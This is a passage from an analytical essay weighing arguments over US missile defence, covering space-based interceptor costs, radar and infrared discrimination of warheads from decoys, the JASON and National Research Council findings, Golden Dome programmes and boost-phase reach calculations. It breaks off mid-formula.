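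Canavan and Edward Teller studied the case in which the attacker shoots at the interceptors first. *Survivability and Effectiveness of Near-Term Strategic Defense* (1990), the laboratory report behind their published paper, estimates the costs of attack and defence for several configurations and a series of moves and countermoves. Light interceptors that could operate on their own did best. According to Canavan, orbital motion gives anti-satellite weapons roughly a tenfold advantage, because they need to clear only the interceptors that are in position. He and Teller still found that small interceptors could be about ten times as cost-effective as the missiles they were meant to stop, even against nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapons, provided the interceptors combined hardening, manoeuvre and decoys of their own.

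If the result is right, building more missiles is a losing response, and Canavan expected a defence with this property to encourage both sides to reduce their arsenals. According to Lair and colleagues, he and Teller proposed a trial of 100 interceptors for one billion dollars before the full constellation.

Other supporters made the economic case more loosely. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985) argued that the assumption that offence must always win was a product of old technology. *The economic common sense of SDI*, an article in a space journal, said Brilliant Pebbles had brought the price of an effective system below 25 billion dollars.

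### What cheap launch changes

The modern case begins with how much easier it has become to put satellites into orbit. Ledebuhr recalls that in the 1980s, launching 2,000 Brilliant Pebbles, about 100 tonnes in all, on single-use rockets seemed a huge undertaking. By June 2025 SpaceX had launched more than 4,300 tonnes of satellites for its Starlink internet service. John Rood, who runs the space company Momentus and worked in the George W. Bush White House, told the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance event that launch costs and small-satellite costs had each fallen by around 95% in 20 years.

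Lair and colleagues put the current price of a dedicated flight on SpaceX's Falcon 9 at 74 million dollars, or about 4,200 dollars a kilogram. At that rate, launching a 50 kg interceptor, the weight Ledebuhr assumes, costs about 210,000 dollars. Ledebuhr based his estimate on Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, which was not yet in regular service when he wrote. He expected it to carry 200 tonnes for less than 100 million dollars, which would cut the interceptor's launch cost to about 25,000 dollars.

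His estimate of under 20 billion dollars for 20,000 interceptors follows from this. He assumes a price of 0.9 million dollars each and five Starship launches, and notes that the original programme would have spent about as much on 2,000 interceptors. He expects mass production to keep the unit price down, with many parts coming from the commercial satellite industry. As evidence that small, capable spacecraft are already routine, he cites Planet Labs, which photographs the Earth with more than 150 satellites weighing five or six kilograms each.

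In Ledebuhr's view, larger numbers would also make each interceptor simpler. The distance between neighbouring satellites in a shell around the Earth shrinks with the square root of their number, so ten times as many would be about a third as far apart. Each would have less distance to cover and could do without the extra rocket stage that the 1980s design needed. Better thrusters would let the satellites fly closer to the missiles, below 300 km, where thin air would otherwise soon drag them down.

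Better sensors are supposed to let the defence fire sooner. According to Lair and colleagues, Canavan argued in 2003 that more sensitive warning satellites would allow it to fire 30 seconds after a launch. An American Physical Society study that year had assumed 45 seconds for solid-fuelled missiles. In the 15 seconds saved, an interceptor moving at six kilometres a second could travel another 90 km. Peters thinks software for matching interceptors to missiles would be easy to develop, and compares it to a ride-hailing app finding the nearest car.

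### Why a partial layer would still help

None of these advocates' arguments depends on the boost layer stopping every missile. SDI's first phase also called for ground-based interceptors to "mop up" the warheads that got past the orbital layer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's 1989 article *The Scaled-Down Look of Star Wars*.

Destroying a missile before it releases its decoys destroys the decoys too, which could be decisive for a small defence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a state fires ten missiles, each releasing one warhead and four other objects that the sensors can't rule out. The defence would then have to shoot at 50 objects. Firing four interceptors at each would take 200, and there are 44 in Alaska and California. If a boost layer had destroyed eight of the ten missiles, only ten objects would remain, and 40 interceptors would be enough.

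Peters likewise counts on the lower layers to deal with missiles that get past the orbital layer. Gopalaswamy and Dant do too, but they think the neglected problem is deciding which missiles the orbital interceptors should leave, because hundreds of launches could be within range of several interceptors at once and nobody would have time to approve each shot.

Peters also sees a political use for partial protection. In *A Missile Defense Review for the United States* (2025), he worries less about an all-out Russian attack than about a dozen missiles fired to frighten the United States into backing down. A defence able to stop at least 100 missiles would remove the option of such a "cheap shot". An attacker who wanted to be sure of getting through would have to fire so many that massive American retaliation became almost certain. Peters would start with a few dozen interceptors in orbit and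 build up to between 1,500 and 2,200. The Heritage Foundation's 2026 assessment, which he wrote, rates the space-based layer "marginal" and every other part of American missile defence "strong".

### The answer to the charge of vulnerability

Critics have long said that an enemy would shoot the interceptors down first. Lair and colleagues cite a 1990 study from the Livermore laboratory, which developed Brilliant Pebbles, that found small ground-launched weapons would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over unprotected interceptors. Supporters do not dispute that the satellites would be targets. Canavan's *Notes on Space, Satellites, and Survivability* (1991) lists Brilliant Pebbles among the satellites most at risk in the near term.

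They reply that the interceptors would have some protection and that destroying a few would achieve little, because they would be thousands of separate satellites rather than groups housed in garages. Ledebuhr adds that the original interceptors could take orders from the ground or, if an enemy had cut the links, act by themselves, so there would be little point in attacking the command system either. But interceptors that can't coordinate may chase the same missile. Canavan estimated that this would reduce the defence's effectiveness by a few percent at first and by as much as 30% later.

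Canavan thought defending satellites against weapons in orbit was cheaper than attacking them, because adding shielding to a satellite costs less than launching the fuel needed to attack it. He was less confident about powerful lasers on the ground, which could burn away shielding more cheaply than the defence could replace it, so heavy shielding would only give the defence time to respond. Peters would replace lost satellites, arguing that commercial rockets could launch new ones during a conflict as quickly as the enemy used up the old ones.

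### Supporters who would skip the boost phase

Some supporters of interceptors in orbit are sceptical of boost-phase defence. *Technological Controversy and US Ballistic Missile Defence* describes a long-running split among supporters of missile defence between those who prefer ground-based interceptors and those who prefer space-based ones. Griffin prefers space, but at the August 2025 event he called going after boosters "basically a fool's errand". He said that with a fleet of reasonable size, the chance of having an interceptor close enough to any given booster is below 1%. Rood also doubted that a hit late in the boost phase was worth the cost. He sees orbital interceptors as a useful part of a larger system, but regards a perfect dome run from space as "unattainium".

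Griffin proposes a different weapon, an interceptor that carries several miniature kill vehicles with sensors suited to objects at room temperature and attacks in midcourse, where it has ten or twenty minutes to get into position. He compared it to firing buckshot at the threat cloud. He tends to believe that over an area as large as the United States, its allies and its fleet, this would cost less than an equivalent ground-based defence, but he knows of no careful study that has compared the two. A commentary in Defense One (2026) objects that using orbital interceptors in midcourse defeats the purpose of going to space, since the decoys are out by then. Griffin accepts that the decoys will be out, and would have his interceptors rule out as many as they could and shoot at everything else.

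## The case that sensors and software can pick out the warhead

Griffin's buckshot brings back the task of finding the warhead in the threat cloud, which supporters of boost-phase defence hoped to avoid. Some specialists think the defence can learn to do this well enough, at least against a small attack, and that the United States has never tried as hard as it should.

The fullest public argument for this view is the National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012). Congress had asked the council to compare boost-phase defence with the alternatives, and its committee read both classified and public reports. The committee advised the Pentagon to spend nothing more on boost-phase weapons and estimated that a fleet of them in orbit would cost at least ten times as much as any other option.

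That left midcourse defence, in which interceptors at a few sites can protect a whole country. Even the earliest midcourse interceptions the committee studied came too late to avoid having to tell the warhead from the other objects. The committee called this the most formidable challenge in midcourse defence and thought the Missile Defense Agency, which develops most of the Pentagon's missile defence systems, had to take it far more seriously.

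### What the committee proposed

In the present system, the kill vehicle observes the objects for about a minute and receives only limited information from the ground. The committee wanted a large radar and the kill vehicle to track the same cloud of objects for more than 100 seconds as the interceptor approached, exchanging data throughout.

Radars would start observing the objects as soon as the missile's engines stopped. The defence would fire its first interceptor before it was sure which object was the warhead. During the flight, ground stations would send the kill vehicle an updated map of the objects, and the kill vehicle would send back its own infrared measurements. If the first interceptor missed or hit the wrong object, the second would still start with all the data the first had collected.

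The committee suspected that planners had resisted this because they did not want to fire before they were confident of the target. It pointed out that supporters of boost-phase defence were willing to fire knowing even less about it.

It also wanted the radars to work in the X-band, at roughly 10 gigahertz, because radars there can use a wide spread of frequencies. A radar can separate two objects along its line of sight only if they are more than about *c/2B* apart, where *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the spread of frequencies in its signal. The older early-warning radars use a spread of only a few megahertz. At five megahertz the limit is 30 metres, while a warhead is about one metre long. Separating objects a metre apart takes 150 megahertz. The early-warning radars' beam is also about two degrees wide, which is 70 km across at a distance of 2,000 km. Because of these two limits,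 several objects can easily appear as one.

### Why a long look with two sensors helps

Observing an object for longer allows more measurements to be averaged, and averaging 100 independent measurements cuts random error to a tenth. It also shows how the object changes. An X-band radar can measure the object's size and how it spins or wobbles, while an infrared sensor can measure the heat it gives off and whether that rises or falls.

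A second kind of sensor helps because it may rule out harmless objects that the first one could not. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cloud holds 30 harmless objects, and that a radar and an infrared sensor each fail to rule out one in five of them. Either sensor alone would leave six. Together they would leave about one if their mistakes were unrelated, but still six if they failed on the same objects.

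The committee's case therefore depends on how often an object that fools the radar also fools the infrared sensor. An object is less likely to resemble a warhead by chance in both radar reflection and heat than in one of them, but a competent attacker will try to make decoys that deceive both sensors. The committee answered that the attacker would have to deceive two different instruments for several minutes, and that a trick that worked against the first interceptor would often have stopped working by the time later ones arrived.

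The National Research Council blamed much of the poor record on neglect. Radar and infrared research had been separate and often in competition. Forty years of infrared measurements from flight tests, including the Homing Overlay Experiment of 1984, had not been analysed. When the council's committee asked for the original measurements, the Missile Defense Agency showed it summaries and did not seem to know where the data were. The council recommended a steady research programme, which it thought could be cheap by the standards of missile defence.

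This is a good reason to doubt that the problem is hopeless, but it doesn't show that the neglected data contain a solution. Outsiders can't check the committee's detailed reasoning on radar because it is in a classified appendix, just as they couldn't check the chapters on countermeasures that the Defense Department withheld in 1988.

The committee concluded publicly that the approach was "by no means a certain solution" but offered a reasonable chance of staying generally ahead of countries such as North Korea and Iran. It did not think a defence against a large Russian or Chinese attack was practical. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2012), a group critical of missile defence, replied on the day of publication that the government should not expand the system before showing that it could cope with decoys.

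### The radars on the ground and at sea

The Pentagon has followed the proposal only in part. The committee wanted five more X-band radars, four beside early-warning radars and one in North Dakota, and a third interceptor site in the north-east. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, an assessment by the Pentagon's testing office for the 2025 fiscal year, lists none of the five radars among the system's sensors. The department chose Fort Drum, New York, as its preferred interceptor site in 2019 but said it did not intend to build there, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*.

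The Sea-Based X-band Radar is still the only X-band radar on that list whose main job is defending the US mainland, although smaller ones in Asia and elsewhere can contribute. Lieutenant General Heath Collins, who directs the Missile Defense Agency, told the House of Representatives in written testimony in April that the radar had finished lengthy maintenance in Hawaii in February, including a new cover for its 20-year-old antenna, and was back on station in the Pacific (Collins, 2026).

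The main addition since 2012 is the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska. The Pentagon ordered it in 2015, and the pandemic and testing delays held it up for years. In June 2025 it tracked a target resembling an intercontinental missile, and Ground-based Midcourse Defense used the data to simulate an interception. The Space Force accepted the radar for operations in December 2025 and took it over from the Missile Defense Agency two months later. It works in the S-band, at lower frequencies than the committee preferred, but it can watch the Pacific approaches continuously. Collins says a software update delivered a year early has improved its discrimination against "additional threats", which he does not name.

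The agency is also trying to improve the old early-warning radars with new object-sorting software. It tested the software on the Alaska radar during the same June 2025 flight. Collins called the result "a huge success" and plans to install the software at all five sites. However, the 2012 report concluded that these radars could contribute almost nothing to picking out a warhead. Better software can use the radar signal more fully, but it can't recover detail the signal lacks. Collins may mean a coarser kind of sorting, such as separating large pieces of a missile from small ones, which would still leave less for the sharper radars to sort.

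### The sensors in orbit

Satellites could follow a missile from launch to impact without depending on where an ally will host a radar. In the early 2010s the Missile Defense Agency tried to build such a system, called the Precision Tracking Space System. The 2012 committee advised against it, finding that movable X-band radars of a type already in production would do the job better at a much lower lifetime cost, and that the satellites would add "little if anything" to discrimination. The Pentagon cancelled the system in 2013, after these objections.

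The agency's new project, the Discriminating Space Sensor, is aimed at the weakness the committee identified. It is meant to track a missile and everything it releases from "birth to death", in Collins's phrase, and tell the dangerous objects from the harmless ones. *Pentagon to Deploy Discriminating Space Sensor for Ballistic Threat*, published by Air & Space Forces Magazine in May 2025, reported that existing launch-detection satellites sometimes struggle to separate real targets from decoys and debris. L3Harris is building the prototypes. The agency plans to launch two in 2029 and test them in orbit, and the Space Force will then decide on the design of an operational system. Golden Dome's first operational capability is due in the summer of 2028, so it will not include the new sensor.

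The satellites already in orbit mostly detect and track. The Pentagon launched six in February 2024 (Albon, 2024, *Pentagon launches six satellites to boost missile tracking capability*). Two were prototypes of the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor, which follows manoeuvring weapons and some ballistic missiles precisely enough to guide an interceptor. In March 2025 they tracked a test target while a Navy destroyer simulated shooting it down. Collins said afterwards that the satellites had proved quick and sensitive enough, and that "algorithm updates" would continue.

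The Space Force plans to build similar sensors into its larger network. A congressional committee wants it to buy 45 satellites, some of which may already be in its plans (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Lawmakers Push for More New Sensors to Track Hypersonic and Ballistic Missiles*). A separate set of warning satellites had passed its critical design review by September 2026 (Camden, 2026, *SSC Completes CDR for Epoch 2 Missile Warning Satellites*). Golden Dome officials want to speed up the tracking sensor with funds from a special budget request, but General Guetlein has warned that doubts about the request could slow the whole programme (Albon, 2026, *The Challenge of Funding Golden Dome*).

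Precise tracking helps discrimination indirectly, by showing where to point a sharper sensor and by helping the defence avoid mixing up the objects' histories. But a satellite may track 30 objects precisely without being able to identify which one is the warhead.

### More shots for each booster

The sorting does not need to be as accurate if the defence can hit more objects. The Pentagon had a programme to put several kill vehicles on one interceptor but had ended it by 2010, reasoning that the missiles it expected over the next few years would not carry countermeasures good enough to defeat existing systems. The 2012 committee had reservations about that decision and regarded the programme as a hedge against imperfect sorting.

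The Next Generation Interceptor revives the idea of putting several kill vehicles on one booster. Collins says it can engage "multiple lethal objects in a complex threat scene". Suppose that sorting leaves five suspicious objects and the defence wants four shots at each. Today that takes 20 interceptors, nearly half the fleet. If each booster carried, to use an illustrative number, four kill vehicles, it would take five. Crews will also be able to repair most faults in the silo within days, while current interceptors can be out of service for months.

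Lockheed Martin's 2024 contract, worth $17 billion, covers the development of 20 interceptors. Collins now expects an experimental flight of two kill vehicles in 2028, two flights of the complete interceptor in 2029, and delivery of the first interceptor in 2030, two years later than planned. The agency is looking for a second supplier because of the motor problems. In August 2026 the second-stage motor passed a firing test under simulated space conditions, and Novelly reported then that the design review had not yet taken place.

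Collins had told senators in April that this review was on track for the end of the year and that the design had no major open problems. He also said that the move to manufacturing was exposing faults in the motor, the unit that measures the interceptor's motion, and some of the sensors (Senate Armed Services Committee hearing transcript, 2026).

The agency has changed the existing interceptors so they can fly on two of their three booster stages. This lets them hit a warhead at shorter range, which gives the defence more time to look before it fires and a better chance of firing twice. The upgrade also improved the ability to pick out warheads when missiles carry countermeasures.

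### What software is supposed to add

The defence has to combine all these measurements. If five sensors each report on 200 objects once a second, it receives 1,000 measurements a second, or 1.2 million in 20 minutes. No human team could compare them in time.

Before software can combine measurements from two sensors, it has to work out which ones belong to the same object. If a radar reports ten objects and an infrared sensor detects ten points of light from another angle, they can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways. Programs can find the best match without trying every pairing, by comparing predicted and observed positions, but objects that travel close together are easy to confuse. If the software swaps the warhead with a piece of debris, it will attribute the warhead's heat to the debris, and the second sensor will have made the result worse.

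Once the matches are right, the software can update its estimate for each object as new data arrive and send the kill vehicle a short list of candidates instead of raw data. Supporters hope this will let the defence combine many mediocre clues, gathered over several minutes from hundreds of objects, to pick out the warhead with confidence. Experiments are needed to show whether programs trained by machine learning do this better than hand-written ones.

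Officials describe the benefits in broad terms. Collins says the existing command network lets "systems not designed to work together" share data, and that in the Middle East it combined satellite and ground measurements and let batteries engage targets beyond the range of their own radars. This shows that fast data sharing works in combat, but it is much weaker evidence that the network can help find a warhead among decoys during a long flight through space, because Iran's missiles had shorter ranges.

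Collins also told the House that his agency was embedding artificial intelligence and machine learning throughout its systems. He described using them for "optimizing weapon systems and resource allocation" during large attacks, that is, choosing which weapon should fire at which target. Guetlein came closer to the sensor problem at the Senate hearing, where he said AI would help "to make sense of a greater array of data" and so improve aiming. Neither claimed that AI had solved discrimination. When a senator asked about staffing, Collins listed AI and machine learning among the "growth areas that we still need to address".

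### What a convincing decoy costs

Defenders of midcourse interception also argue that critics understate how hard the attacker's job is. The 2012 committee warned against assuming that a countermeasure possible in theory will work in practice, especially against several kinds of sensor observing for a long time. During the Cold War, the United States and Britain tried to develop decoys and similar devices that their commanders could rely on, with mixed success. A newer missile state has less experience and fewer chances to test.

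An attacker has to flight-test its decoys to trust them, but the United States may be watching, and each flight could give American engineers the measurements they need to recognize the decoy later. An attacker who skips the tests keeps its decoys secret but can't be sure that they will separate properly or fool anyone. North Korea announced a decoy test in June 2024 that probably failed, which suggests that even releasing decoys can go wrong.

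Decoys also take up weight and space that the attacker could use for a warhead or for more range. This loss may be small, since the committee accepted that countermeasures can in principle be light, credible and easy to release. Uncertainty about whether the decoys would work is probably a bigger problem for the attacker. It might force a government considering a small attack to fire more missiles than it had planned, or to hold back.

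The defence has a testing problem too. The Pentagon's testing office has reported since 2021 that adversaries are developing missiles faster than the Missile Defense Agency can produce targets and computer models to represent them. It also finds that tests have included too little variety in realistic countermeasures. It says Ground-based Midcourse Defense can counter a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures", but only with support from the full set of sensors.

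## The case that the attacker keeps the advantage

The third camp expects any country that can build a long-range missile to go beyond simple countermeasures. The physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe made its case before SDI, in the March 1968 *Scientific American*. They argued that China could get past the Johnson administration's planned defence against Chinese missiles with measures that cost far less than the defence itself. The objection is harder to answer today because each kill vehicle destroys only one object, whereas the nuclear-armed interceptors of that time might have destroyed several at once.

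Garwin and ten other physicists and engineers also applied the argument to the planned forerunner of Ground-based Midcourse Defense. In *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), they concluded that the system would be ineffective even against a limited attack by a new missile state.

### The attacker moves second

A missile defence takes years to build, and much of the work happens in public. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which published the 2000 report with MIT, says the panel needed only open literature because the United States had already chosen the sensors and interceptors it would deploy. The panel warned that any potential attacker would do the same analysis. It assumed the defence would have everything the Pentagon planned for 2010 or later, but still expected attackers to have countermeasures ready before the much weaker first stage was in place.

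The Alaska discrimination radar took ten years from order to acceptance, long enough for an opponent to study its location and purpose. The defence can change its software much faster, as Collins's early update shows, but the new software can still use only what the radar measures.

Russia and China have already responded to American plans. The American Physical Society lists weapons that President Putin has announced as answers to US missile defence, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle. Neither travels through space, so sorting objects there would not help against them. The Pentagon reported in 2019 that China was developing decoys, jamming and manoeuvring warheads, among other things.

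Major weapons take a decade or more to develop and should stay useful for another decade. Planners on each side must therefore guess what the other will have in 20 years. They tend to assume the worst, so even a defence that works poorly can provoke a full response.

### What the attacker can change

Public reports describe a few broad kinds of countermeasure. Decoys imitate the warhead, while disguise makes the warhead resemble the harmless objects around it. Concealment makes the warhead harder to detect, and jamming interferes with the radar's signals. A manoeuvring warhead leaves the path that the defence predicted. Saturation means sending more warheads than the defence can engage, on one missile or on many fired together. The attacker can also strike the defence's radars or blind its sensors with a nuclear explosion in space.

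Better sorting helps the defender against decoys and disguised warheads. It does not help against additional real warheads, or when the attacker blinds the sensors that supply the data for sorting.

Disguise is a problem for a defence that relies on knowing how a warhead looks, because the attacker controls the appearance of every object in the threat cloud, including the warhead. The attacker only needs to vary the objects enough that the defence can't safely rule them out, which doesn't require perfect copies.

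### What one more decoy costs each side

Sceptics apply Nitze's cost test to a single added decoy. Suppose the decoy costs the attacker *a*, an interceptor costs *c*, the defence fires *k* interceptors at each suspicious object, and the sensors fail to rule out a share *p* of decoys. Each new decoy then costs the defence *p × k × c* on average. The defence keeps pace only if this is less than *a*, so *p* must be smaller than *a/(k × c)*.

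If the defence fires four of today's interceptors, *k × c* is 280 million dollars. Suppose, for illustration, that a decoy cost the attacker one million dollars. The defence could then mistake at most one decoy in 280 for a warhead without spending more on interceptors than the attacker spent on decoys. At ten million dollars a decoy, the limit would be one in 28. The defence can't reach such rates just by making its classifier stricter, because a stricter classifier also misses more warheads.

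The most authoritative public statement of this argument comes from JASON, the scientific panel that reviewed Brilliant Pebbles in 1989. Congress asked it to study how to tell warheads from decoys, and the Missile Defense Agency gave it full access. In the unclassified summary, *MDA Discrimination* (2010), the panel wrote that an attacker with "a reasonable amount of time, money, initiative, and expertise" could "(in principle)" field countermeasures that the defence could not handle "at any reasonable marginal cost".

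The word "marginal" allows for a high initial cost. An attacker may have to spend years and a great deal of money on its first reliable countermeasure, but further copies are cheap, and the defence has to pay to deal with each one.

But a bad exchange rate isn't always decisive. The American Physical Society notes that the advantage at any moment also depends on how much each side is prepared to spend. The United States could afford to spend many times more than North Korea on each step in the competition, but it could not do the same against China. Money also doesn't help once an attack has begun, because the defence then has only the interceptors already in its silos.

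### Even a small attack may be too large

In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Lamb and Grego (2026) test the argument against the narrower aims that Golden Dome's officials have put first. Their examples come from an Atlantic Council report that argues for homeland defence.

North Korea may soon be able to fire 20 missiles with several warheads each. A Russian submarine crew acting without authority could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads, and a dozen missiles fired by Russia or China to intimidate Washington could carry 60. Even one missile launched by accident could carry five to ten. At four interceptors per warhead, ten warheads would take 40 of the 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and the submarine's warheads would take about 400, even if the sensors recognized every decoy.

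These numbers are strong evidence against the present system. They show that an attacker with plenty of warheads may not need decoys, but not that sorting warheads from decoys is useless. The extra kill vehicles on the Next Generation Interceptor would help against such an attacker, though the American Physical Society says only 21 of these interceptors are planned for deployment.

The sceptical reports are less independent than their number suggests. Lamb and Grego also led the American Physical Society study, and Steve Fetter, a physicist at the University of Maryland, worked on both that study and the 2000 report. JASON's summary is therefore especially useful to the sceptics, because the agency whose programme was being examined sponsored JASON's study and the panel saw the secret data.

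### What JASON found inside the agency

The panel said the agency had recognized the problem late. At the agency's request, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, had brought together outside scientists to challenge the theory behind discrimination. They began without inside knowledge, as an attacker would, but later received it and continued as the "Black Team".

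The agency's approach "changed radically" in 2006, following their recommendations, according to the summary. It gave up some long-held assumptions, which the summary does not name, and adopted a more realistic view of the threat, of countermeasures and of the equipment it would need. The first interceptors had gone into their silos in Alaska two years earlier.

JASON credited the agency with accepting the criticism and starting new programmes at once. But expensive hardware was already in place, and the agency could not easily change its existing contracts. The panel feared that the threat would develop faster than the new approach. It found the agency neither agile nor flexible, and doubted it could keep up with opponents developing decoys.

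Some of the summary's findings favour the defence. The panel judged the development of radars such as the Sea-Based X-band Radar effective. It also found that "much remains to be learned" about whether countermeasures are practical and how well they work. It thought a main aim of the defence should be to make countermeasures difficult, costly and uncertain for the attacker, if possible. The National Research Council expressed a similar hope two years later. The two panels disagreed more about how far the defence could raise the attacker's costs than about the physics.

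### "In principle" and in North Korea

Supporters of missile defence reply that North Korea does not necessarily have a countermeasure just because a physicist can describe it. Lamb and Grego (2025) argue in *Golden Dome* that expecting the present system to succeed requires optimistic assumptions about the adversary's ability to field countermeasures. Supporters can answer that predictions of failure rest on pessimistic assumptions about the same ability.

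The 2000 panel openly assumed that a country's skill with countermeasures matches its skill with missiles, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System*, written by a panel member. The article adds that analysts have to ask what a state is capable of building, because it may develop countermeasures unseen. This is prudent for someone designing a defence, but it can't show what any particular country has built.

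Sceptics rely heavily on one document, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999). Its analysts expected countries such as North Korea, Iran and Iraq to use readily available technology for their first countermeasures. They wrote that these countries "could" develop countermeasures by the time they flight-tested their missiles, and that Russia and China would probably be willing to sell the know-how. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2010) concluded from this that American missile defence would be obsolete once a country such as Iran tested its first intercontinental missile.

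That conclusion goes further than the estimate does. The American Physical Society also strengthens the wording, reporting that such states "would likely" have developed countermeasures by then. According to the original preface, some analysts already thought the emphasis on missiles that countries "could" develop gave too much weight to implausible outcomes. Later events gave their criticism some support. The estimate projected that by 2015 the United States would most likely face intercontinental missiles from North Korea, probably from Iran and possibly from Iraq. North Korea first tested one successfully in 2017, Iran still had none in early 2025, and Iraq never built any.

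North Korea has also demonstrated less with countermeasures than the estimate would suggest. Seven years after that first successful test, it announced the decoy flight that probably failed. It has flown manoeuvring warheads on shorter-range missiles but, according to the American Physical Society, has not yet demonstrated such countermeasures on a long-range one.

The history of richer countries supports the defenders here. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* describes Britain's Chevaline programme as troubled and American work on countermeasures as slow. The US Air Force sped up its work in 1961, yet by 1967 only its Titan II missiles carried purpose-built countermeasures. The first system for the Minuteman missile did not fully hide the warhead, and the Air Force decided to buy only 150. By 1978 the main American programme, which also worked on new re-entry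 vehicles, had cost $9.4 billion in 2024 prices.

The Soviet Union tried three countermeasures against its own experimental defence in 1961. According to the defence's chief designer, his operators recognized the decoys, the second device failed to open, and a change of radar tactics defeated the third. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and a later Soviet commission rated the same projects highly.

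These histories are about the cost of getting started, so they don't refute JASON's claim about marginal cost. Much of the American work was also on a harder problem, because Soviet defences might engage warheads inside the atmosphere, where light decoys fail. The Air Force lost interest in decoys partly because extra warheads cost about as much and were more certain to get through. A country with few warheads can't so easily add more instead.

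CSIS also mentions that American-built defences in Ukraine have shot down Russian missiles equipped with countermeasures. Those missiles had much shorter ranges, and the defences hit them inside the atmosphere, so these interceptions are weak evidence of how well midcourse defence would work.

In 2014 analysts at RAND, a research institute, recommended tighter export controls on countermeasure technology. Their recommendation assumes that outside help matters and that governments can restrict it. But according to Nextgov's *Technology That Undercuts Missile Defense Should Face Tighter Export Controls, Report Says* (2014), some of this technology is almost indistinguishable from what goes into the target missiles used in defence tests, so a country could develop countermeasures under cover of building test targets.

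How reliable a decoy must be depends on what the attacker wants. A government planning to fire first needs to know that its warheads will get through, but one that wants only to deter Washington needs the president to doubt that the defence will stop them all. The 1999 analysts thought missiles need not be highly reliable either, because their value lay mainly in the threat to use them. They also expected new missile states to rely on few flight tests, perhaps only one. The American Physical Society adds that a country could test some countermeasures adequately on the ground, out of sight. These points weaken the argument that a country has to reveal its decoys to benefit from them.

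### Eighty-nine pages

Only eight pages of JASON's study are public. The Pentagon released them in October 2016 after a request from Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists. In the accompanying letter, it said it was withholding another 89 pages in full because they concern military systems, technology and the vulnerabilities of defences. An account of how the defence recognizes a warhead would help an attacker hide one.

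Secrecy handicaps both sides of the debate. JASON warned that the evidence for several of its findings appears only in the classified report. Sceptics therefore can't tell whether the measurements show particular countermeasures failing, and supporters can't cite such measurements if they exist. The 2000 panel did not believe that classified information would significantly change its conclusions, but outsiders can't check that, or an official's assurance that the system can handle "additional threats". CSIS observes that analysts without access have to rely on hypothetical cases of how good countermeasures could be.

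Outsiders can still judge the physics, the published prices and the schedules. They also know that in 2010 a panel with full access did not consider the problem solved. They have much less information about Golden Dome, whose details Lamb and Grego describe as still largely secret.

As a partial remedy, JASON proposed that the Missile Defense Agency fund government-sponsored laboratories and university groups that would have full inside knowledge but act independently of the agency. They would design countermeasures, simulate them against the defence and, where justified, build them and fly them in interception tests. People whose careers did not depend on the defence succeeding would then make the attacker's case. JASON also wanted the agency's staff to work alongside the intelligence analysts who study foreign missiles.

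Aftergood (2016) wrote in *JASON on BMD Midcourse Discrimination (2010)* that it was not immediately clear whether the Missile Defense Agency had acted on JASON's advice. The American Physical Society reports that in 2018 the agency was still developing its own models of enemy missiles, which the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated. In 2019, government auditors found that the two agencies were trying to work together more closely.

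## Can interceptors in orbit reach a missile in time?

The sceptics' argument about decoys applies only after a missile has released them, so the case for boost-phase interception depends on whether an interceptor can reach the missile before then. Much of this is geometry, which outsiders can check without secret data.

In a September 2026 study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, Lair and colleagues took the model that Canavan and Teller used in 1990 to argue for Brilliant Pebbles and put in current figures for missiles, interceptors and launch prices. Supporters of the 1990 argument can hardly object to the method, though they may dispute the new figures.

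### Time and reach

An interceptor has only the time between its own firing and the moment the missile's engines stop. That is the missile's burn time minus the release time, in which the defence has to detect the launch, judge whether it is a threat, work out the missile's path, choose an interceptor and send the order. Multiplying the remaining time by the interceptor's speed gives its reach:

reach = (burn time − release time) × interceptor speed

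North Korea's Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds. If the defence takes 45 seconds to fire, 244 seconds remain, in which an interceptor moving at 6 km a second can travel about 1,460 km. Russia's solid-fuelled Topol burns for 186 seconds, which leaves 141 seconds and a reach of about 850 km. The area an interceptor can cover grows with the square of its reach, so it covers about a third as much area against the Topol as against the Hwasong-15.

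The 45 seconds come from a 2003 study by the American Physical Society. Clouds can hide a launch from satellites until the missile has climbed to about 7 km, which takes about 30 seconds for a solid-fuelled missile and about 45 for a slower liquid-fuelled one. The study allowed another 15 to 20 seconds to work out where the missile was heading. The total is 45 seconds for a solid-fuelled missile and 65 for a liquid-fuelled one. The Hwasong-15 is liquid-fuelled, so using 45 seconds in that example favours the defence. The National Research Council made the same assumptions in 2012.

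Lair and colleagues use 45 seconds for every missile because sensors have improved since 2003. They also try 30 seconds, which is Canavan's figure, and 15. Firing after 15 seconds would require a breakthrough in sensors and a highly automated system, and would leave a human commander practically no time to decide. Such a system might also fire at a peaceful space launch.

The speed of 6 km a second is optimistic too. According to Lair and colleagues, 1987 technology would have produced an interceptor that flew at about 1 km a second, and the one lost in the failed flight of October 1992 was meant to reach 2 km a second. The 2003 study described anything much above 5 km a second as highly aspirational, and Lair and colleagues think 4 km a second is the most feasible speed. Their model also assumes that the interceptor reaches full speed instantly. A real one would need time to accelerate,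 and the delay would matter most against fast-burning missiles.

### The absentee ratio

The model finds the absentee ratio, the number of interceptors in orbit for each one within reach of a launch, by dividing one area by another. The larger area is the band of the Earth's surface that the satellites pass over, from the latitude of the northernmost missile field to the same latitude in the south. The smaller one is the circle around the launch area within which an interceptor can arrive in time:

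*A* = 4*E*² sin *L* / (*R* + *r*)²

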